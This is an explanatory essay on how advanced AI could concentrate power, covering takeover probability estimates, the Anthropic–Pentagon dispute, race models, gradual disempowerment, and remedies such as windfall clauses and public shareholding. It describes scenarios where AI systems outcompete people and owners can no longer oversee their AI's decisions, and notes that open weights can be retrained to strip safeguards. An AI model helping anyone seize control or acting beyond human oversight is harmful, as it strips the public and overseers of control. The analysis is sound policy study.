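In November 2026 Forethought's newsletter published the writer nonplus's probabilities for the main routes to extreme concentration of power. Nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what those controlling it intend. Someone who accepted this estimate but saw only a 50 per cent chance of both assumptions holding would put the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 11.5 per cent.

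Most of the risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. Nonplus considers these less likely mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it.

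The numbers rest almost entirely on judgement. Nonplus combined gut estimates with the results of a simple model, but the model's inputs are also gut estimates, about more detailed questions. Breaking a question down can reveal a forgotten obstacle and help people see where they disagree, but it adds no data. Suppose a route has three steps, each with a 40 per cent chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The whole route then has a 6.4 per cent chance. At 30 per cent a step, the chance is 2.7 per cent, and at 50 per cent a step, it is 12.5 per cent. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether 30, 40 or 50 per cent was right, so nonplus gives wide ranges. The estimates cannot be checked against a historical frequency, because no group of 25 people has ever controlled the world.

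The 8 per cent figure also leaves out some ways a developer could become politically powerful. If a company's leader and a head of government took power together, both might be among the few people in control, but this would not count as a company-only route. The figure also excludes a company that could block any tax or regulation it disliked but did not control the future.

The 8 per cent estimate for company leaders covers every future with aligned superintelligence, including those in which no company gets far ahead, but the last step in the economic argument concerns only futures in which one does. If one company gained an overwhelming lead in a fifth of the futures with aligned superintelligence, and every takeover by a company's leader happened in that fifth, the chance of a takeover given such a lead would be 40 per cent. The estimate is therefore compatible with thinking that an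 overwhelming economic lead would be very dangerous.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A government can resist a supplier by refusing to buy from it. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this term, and Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

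The Department had used two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

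According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a disagreement between the two sides over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The majority held that weighing these risks was a matter for the president and the secretary of war.

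The ruling lets the government exclude a developer whose terms it dislikes, but excluding Anthropic hardly reduced the company's wealth. The whole contract was worth just over 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its sales kept growing quickly throughout the dispute.

The Department could also do without Claude because it had signed similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. If Claude had been far ahead of every other model, removing it would have weakened the armed forces, and Hegseth might have had to accept Anthropic's terms. Refusing to buy is therefore a good defence only when the company has close rivals, which the dominant company in the economic argument would not have.

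Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. People can agree with them whether they worry more about corporate power or government power, because a private company tried to limit what an elected government's armed forces could do, and the government insisted on removing a contractual limit on mass surveillance of its own citizens, leaving only the limits set by law.

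### Antitrust and emergency powers

The US government can also ask the courts to break up a monopoly or change how it does business. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, which then controlled most of the country's oil refining. Such cases can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won in August 2024. The judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025, when he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

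American antitrust law might not apply to a developer that grew by making the best product. It forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, but it allows them to win every customer on merit. If a developer captured most of the economy this way, courts might have no grounds to punish it, so Congress would have to pass a new law to restrain it.

The government can act faster under emergency powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders first. In December 1917 the government took control of the railroads for the war effort, and returned them to their owners in 1920. But when President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. A court might similarly block the seizure of an AI developer, though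 Congress could then authorise it.

A developer is also physically vulnerable, because its AI runs on large numbers of chips that need buildings and electricity. Police can enter a data centre, and a utility can cut off its power. Moving the software abroad would help only if another government let the developer use enough chips there. The state would lose much of this advantage if the developer's AI ran its police force and electricity grid, so it has a reason to keep those systems independent of the developer while it still can.

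### Voluntary commitments and the bills in Congress

The US government has so far asked developers to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls.

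Görgen, a critic of the arrangement, notes that an external auditor would report to a committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority would receive the reports or could impose sanctions. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be. President Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues, and suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, without defining its powers.

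Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own institution, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how developers should report incidents. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe the leading companies as creating a national self-governing structure. Industries often write their own technical standards, and AI developers understand their systems better than most officials do. But a company that was gaining too much power could not be relied on to report itself, so this kind of regulation does little to test whether a company could turn economic strength into political control.

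Access to politicians gives developers some influence over the rules. Görgen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dined alone with Trump two days before the White House event, and the next day gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. The dinner came two days after the appeals court had ruled against Anthropic. The company could get a meeting with the president, but it had failed to stop his administration from blacklisting it.

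Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

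These proposals mainly address dangerous models. A developer could pass every safety test and still come to dominate the economy. If models needed approval only for release, the developer could also keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Evaluators inside the companies would help a government notice a growing lead, and limits on capability growth could stop the lead from widening.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace METR has measured, models' time horizons would grow about 32-fold in that time. Any of the bills would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

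### If the state takes the power for itself

A government that stopped a developer from becoming too powerful might keep the power for itself. After the United States built the first atomic bombs, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear materials and the plants that made them under government ownership. Private companies could not own reactors until a 1954 law allowed it. Advanced AI would be harder to monopolise because companies already own it and sell it to more than a billion people. But a government that considered it as important as nuclear weapons could still try to take ownership of it.

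When an industry becomes a state's main source of income, the state can take it over, as happened with oil. Mexico took over its foreign oil companies in 1938, and Saudi Arabia completed its purchase of the oil company Aramco in 1980. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, and the British company that had owned the industry recovered a share in 1954, but only after Britain and the United States had backed a coup against Iran's prime minister. An American AI developer would have no stronger government to turn to if the US government decided to take it over.

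Nationalisation would prevent a company's leader from taking control, but it could ease the routes to control that nonplus considers more likely. It would give a president, who already commands the armed forces, direct authority over the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues warn that a powerful head of state could push for military AI to put the leader's orders first, despite nominal legal limits. A private developer that could refuse, as Anthropic did, would be one obstacle to this.

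Public ownership could be safer if no single official controlled the AI. Important uses could require approval from several people in different branches of government, and the models could follow the law even when the president told them not to. Legislators would need to set up these protections before AI replaced the officials and soldiers who can now refuse an illegal order.

A president and a developer could also decide they would gain more by cooperating. The president could protect the company from antitrust cases and buy only its models, and the company could give the president access to capabilities that Congress and the opposition lacked. The company would have political power only as long as the alliance lasted. It would have little bargaining power if the president could seize its computers, but much more if the president's own security depended on its AI.

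### Gradual disempowerment

All these outcomes leave some people in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that everybody could instead lose control, including the owners of AI companies, without any AI plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they have needed people to function. People also influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work matters more. For example, a government that ruins its workers also ruins its tax base.

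Workers have received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI replaced most workers and governments didn't redistribute income, people would have less money to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. States funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens.

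The LessWrong essay compares states with fully automated economies to countries that live on oil revenue, which usually have poor political records. Norway is an exception, but it has two protections. It was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. An established democracy that fully automated its economy would lose the second protection.

Competition would make owners lose control of their businesses. An executive who can check 20 decisions a day would check a tenth of them if the company made 200 a day, but only a thousandth if its AI made 20,000. A company that slowed its AI down so that people could check more decisions would lose business to one that did not. Owners might remain rich and keep the legal right to overrule their AI, but they would no longer understand the business well enough to know when to do so.

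People could become richer while losing influence over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Governments might try to prevent this, but companies that grew rich by replacing people with AI could spend the money on changing policy and public opinion, which would let them replace more people.

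Kulveit and colleagues also think that solving alignment, so that each AI system does what its designers intended, would not be enough to keep people in control. Owners could ask an obedient AI to warn them before they lost control, and citizens could ask theirs which policies would protect them, but the warnings would help only if people acted on them. A company that acted alone would still lose business to its competitors.

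*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is open to doubt, because a gradual process gives people time to react. Workers who lost their jobs could still elect a government that slowed AI down.

A developer with no serious rivals would face less competitive pressure to move quickly. It could take the time to have people check its AI's decisions, although military competition between countries might still lead governments to rush it. If several developers were about equally advanced, it would be hard for any of them to dominate the others, but also hard for any of them to slow down.

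## Would spreading advanced AI more widely be better, and how could it be done?

Keeping several developers level would make it harder for any of them to dominate, but it might also make a catastrophic accident more likely. A developer with a two-week lead can't spend a year checking its models for dangerous behaviour and still finish first, as it could with a two-year lead.

### Racing and safety

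Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model this trade-off. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

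When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and the risk of catastrophe from AGI is higher. One reason is that a firm with many rivals has more to gain from overtaking them. One of two equal firms has a 50 per cent chance of winning and can add at most 50 points, while one of ten equal firms has a 10 per cent chance and can add up to 90.

Reaching AGI is worth the risk to the winning firm only if few enough firms are racing, but above that critical number the firms keep racing anyway. For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. The winner then expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so a firm without rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival continues, a firm that drops out expects −80, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe and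 has no chance of winning, while a firm that stays in with an even chance of winning expects −50.

A bigger catastrophe would not change this choice. If the loss were 2,000, both options would be worse by 720, but staying in would still be better by 30. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about when firms deploy AGI. The reasoning fails if dropping out makes a catastrophe much less likely, for instance because the remaining firms then slow down.

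Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean, that companies may want regulation for selfish reasons. A rule that binds all of them would let each one spend more on safety without falling behind its competitors.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety work. This is a reason to be careful about restricting chips. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about concentration would want.

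*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race using illustrative numbers. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Number of labs | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
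| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the model's settings so that a race between three labs would reproduce them. The table is therefore no evidence that the real risk is near 75 per cent. It is better evidence that the race gets riskier with more labs, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which has a different structure, gives the same result.

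Gan's labs keep slowing down until another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by less than

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent. κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π (pi) is the winner's prize as a share of everything at stake. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent. A reduction of that size would raise the chance of survival from 50 to about 54 per cent, and racing labs would reject any smaller reduction. Under a common rule the threshold is just r, because the labs jointly bear the whole hazard and one of them wins the prize however fast they go.

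Competition can also make firms too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay its own release to learn from rivals' experiments. This seems to describe frontier developers in 2026 poorly, since they release new models every few months.

More importantly, these race models count only the danger of an accident and leave out the harm that one unchecked winner could do with AI that works perfectly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent with one developer and 20 per cent with three. If there is no catastrophe, a lone developer seizes lasting control 20 per cent of the time, and one of the three does so 5 per cent of the time. The total chance of a terrible outcome is then 28 per cent with one developer and 24 per cent with three, so three are better if both outcomes are equally bad. But people who agree on all these probabilities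 can still disagree about the policy. Someone who considered a seizure of control only half as bad as a catastrophe would prefer one developer, because the weighted totals would be 19 per cent with one and 22 per cent with three.

Several remedies avoid part of this trade-off by limiting what a winner can do or keep, without adding competitors.

### Cotra's two rules

Cotra accepts that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work, and doubts that anyone could keep several companies exactly level. Cotra instead favours two rules, with outside inspectors to check that developers follow them.

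One possible rule would require developers to offer for sale any model they use internally. This would weaken the feedback loop in which a leading company uses its private model to help build the next one. Rivals could use the model for their own research, and governments could use it to defend themselves. Cotra fears that without such a rule, the only adequate protection against the leading company's AI might be that same AI, which the company could keep to itself.

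The rule would make a developer share its model but not its chips, so a developer with ten times a rival's computing capacity could still run ten times as many copies. It could also technically comply while charging a price nobody would pay, so a regulator would have to supervise prices and capacity too.

A more serious objection is that the rule could put dangerous models on sale. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to either sell Mythos Preview, which is good at finding security flaws, to everyone or stop using it. Requiring sales only to vetted buyers, including competitors, would reduce this danger and keep most of the benefit. If a government also required approval before release, as one bill in Congress would, a developer could not use a model for its own research until it was approved.

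No developer had adopted the rule by late 2026, and no government required it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, relied partly on internal models that the public could not buy.

Cotra's other rule is meant to keep a developer from turning wealth into political control. Developers would train their models to put the law above the company's orders, and internal controls would make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. An AI that ran a police force could then refuse an illegal order from the company that built it.

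Having models put the law above their developer's wishes would not stop a developer from getting rich lawfully, and it would give more power to whoever makes and interprets the law. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted stricter limits on surveillance than the law set, and a model that put the law first might have had no reason to insist on them. A reader of Cotra's essay thinks that nationalisation is more likely than a company takeover, and that the executive branch could end up deciding what frontier models are trained to value. The rule would protect people from such a government only if the law restrained the president and the models followed it even when the president ordered otherwise.

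Developers already train models to refuse many illegal requests, but each company writes its own policy and can change it. No government had made Cotra's rule compulsory by late 2026.

### Open release

Publishing models or methods makes a lead harder to keep. Gan finds that in the ideal case, where every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, it would also end the race, because no lab could get ahead and so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each lab would have to consider the whole hazard it created. The labs would slow down to the same pace as under a common rule.

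Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short: a lab that publishes late keeps a head start, labs can hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read what labs publish. Releasing a model's weights also differs from publishing discoveries, because a developer can do it without explaining how it trained the model. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so they limit what leaders can charge but do not remove the reward for being first.

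Open weights also carry a safety risk. Users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This matters far more for a model that can break into a power company's computers than for one that writes advertisements.

This is the most widely adopted proposal, mainly because of Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic still keep their most capable models closed.

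### Competition policy

Antitrust authorities could block mergers between developers and review deals that move a company's staff and technology without formally buying it. They could also require companies that own chip or cloud businesses to supply rival developers on equal terms, or to separate those businesses from their AI laboratories. These measures would make it harder for a company to get ahead by controlling what its competitors need, or to turn a technical lead into lasting profits. Wheeler, the former telecommunications regulator, wants antitrust authorities to act before an AI bust lets the largest firms absorb the others.

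The main argument against preserving competitors comes from the race models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, and each rescue would keep one more developer in the race. This objection applies less to limits on vertical integration. If Google had to sell computing capacity to Anthropic on the same terms as to its own laboratory, the number of frontier developers would stay the same, though Anthropic might move faster.

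Most large economies have competition laws that cover AI companies, but governments have used them cautiously. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in 2024 and let it stand. By late 2026 no government had forced a frontier developer to separate from a chip or cloud business. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would make companies split their AI and non-AI operations, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, but its purpose is to give the public shares in the AI part.

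### The windfall clause

Society could also let one developer win and share out the money. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits before anyone knows who will earn them. The rate would depend on a company's yearly profit before tax as a share of world output. Their illustrative schedule has four bands:

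| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Portion donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. If world output is $100 trillion and a developer makes $2 trillion in profit, it owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, or about 10 per cent of that profit. A developer that made $20 trillion would owe $6.8 trillion and keep $13.2 trillion, so the clause would spread the gains without preventing extreme concentration. It would also leave the developer in control of its AI.

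In 2020 Saudi Aramco was the only company with enough profit to reach the 1 per cent band. Nvidia's latest quarterly operating profit, annualised, is $310 billion, or about 0.24 per cent of world output, so it would now reach that band and owe roughly $1.8 billion a year. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter and would owe nothing. A clause that bound only developers could therefore miss much of the windfall.

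Signing a windfall clause early is cheap because any one company probably won't earn windfall profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) considered a company with a 1 per cent chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but they put the expected cost in 2019 at only about $650 million. The low expected cost helps legally, since American courts judge a company's gifts by what its directors could expect when they promised them.

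The promise costs far more once success looks close. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in ten years, costs roughly $200 billion today. Directors of a leading developer would find the promise much harder to justify to shareholders in 2026 than in 2019.

Critics ask why governments shouldn't just tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes might be better, but note that a windfall clause needs individual companies to agree to it, not a political majority. A clause could also send money abroad, whereas taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. An accountant in Kenya who lost work to an American developer's AI would get nothing from a US tax unless Congress chose to share the revenue.

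Companies might also evade the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of subsidiaries so that a developer could not hide money in them. But a developer that spent all its revenue on research and computer rental would report no profit, however powerful it became. They suggest basing payments on the company's market value instead, though a developer might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

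No major developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 research, came closest by capping investors' returns, but it removed the cap in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant resembles another version of the proposal, in which a nonprofit receives new shares if the company becomes extremely valuable.

### Shares for foundations and the public

Foundations and governments could own part of each developer from the start, which would give them a share of its profits without waiting for a windfall. If their shares carried votes, they could also influence how the developer used its power. This is already partly in place through the OpenAI Foundation and, on a smaller scale, Anthropic's fund for public benefit. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so to restrain the company they would mostly have to restrain themselves.

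Public shareholding gained support in 2026. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). It later discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, and Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The fund would resemble Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

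The 5 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, or around $125 for each American. If OpenAI were worth $50 trillion, the stake would be worth more than $7,000 for each American. Like the windfall clause, it would pay out most when concentration was worst, but others would still own the remaining 95 per cent of the company.

A government that owned shares would also profit from the companies it regulates. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a fund held equal stakes in all developers, the government would have less reason to favour one of them, but the fund would still lose money whenever regulation hurt the whole industry.

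Sanders's bill goes much further: it would give the public half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, through a one-time tax payable in shares. Newsday reports that Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion and pay each American over $1,000 a year. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares.

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work abroad. It would also create a new concentration of control, because seven people would cast half the votes at every large American developer. But such a fund might slow the race. It would gain nothing when one of its companies won at another's expense, so it would have a financial reason to make them all adopt the safer pace in Gan's model, though foreign developers would not have to follow.

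Neither plan had taken effect by late 2026. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. That month, WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the legal authority for a transfer of OpenAI shares was unclear and that Anthropic was not in similar talks. However, the bill's text, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Anthropic's own proposal for a sovereign wealth fund. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

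A government could also build AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that put safety before speed could improve welfare in some circumstances, partly by making private firms more cautious. Switzerland is pursuing something similar, according to UChicago Harris. Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, but it was far behind the frontier, so it put little pressure on the leading companies.

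### Decentralised systems first

Williams wants to prevent any developer from getting ahead. Treaties would limit AGI research on closed, proprietary models, and economic penalties would make racing less profitable for companies and states. Governments would move funding to decentralised collective intelligence, the networks of people and machines that Williams hopes will come first. They would also monitor AI development for signs that one system was about to monopolise it.

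The treaties would have the usual problem that a country gains by staying out while others slow down. They would also have to define a closed model, since a developer might publish an old version and keep the new one. Even if countries solved these problems, the case for the plan depends on Williams's claim that whichever kind of intelligence comes first locks itself in, which his equations do not establish. Delaying AGI might still be worthwhile for safety, but that would not require replacing it with a decentralised network.

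No government has adopted the plan, and no such network can yet do the work of a frontier model. If somebody built one, its members would still need computers to run it, and a few large American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity.
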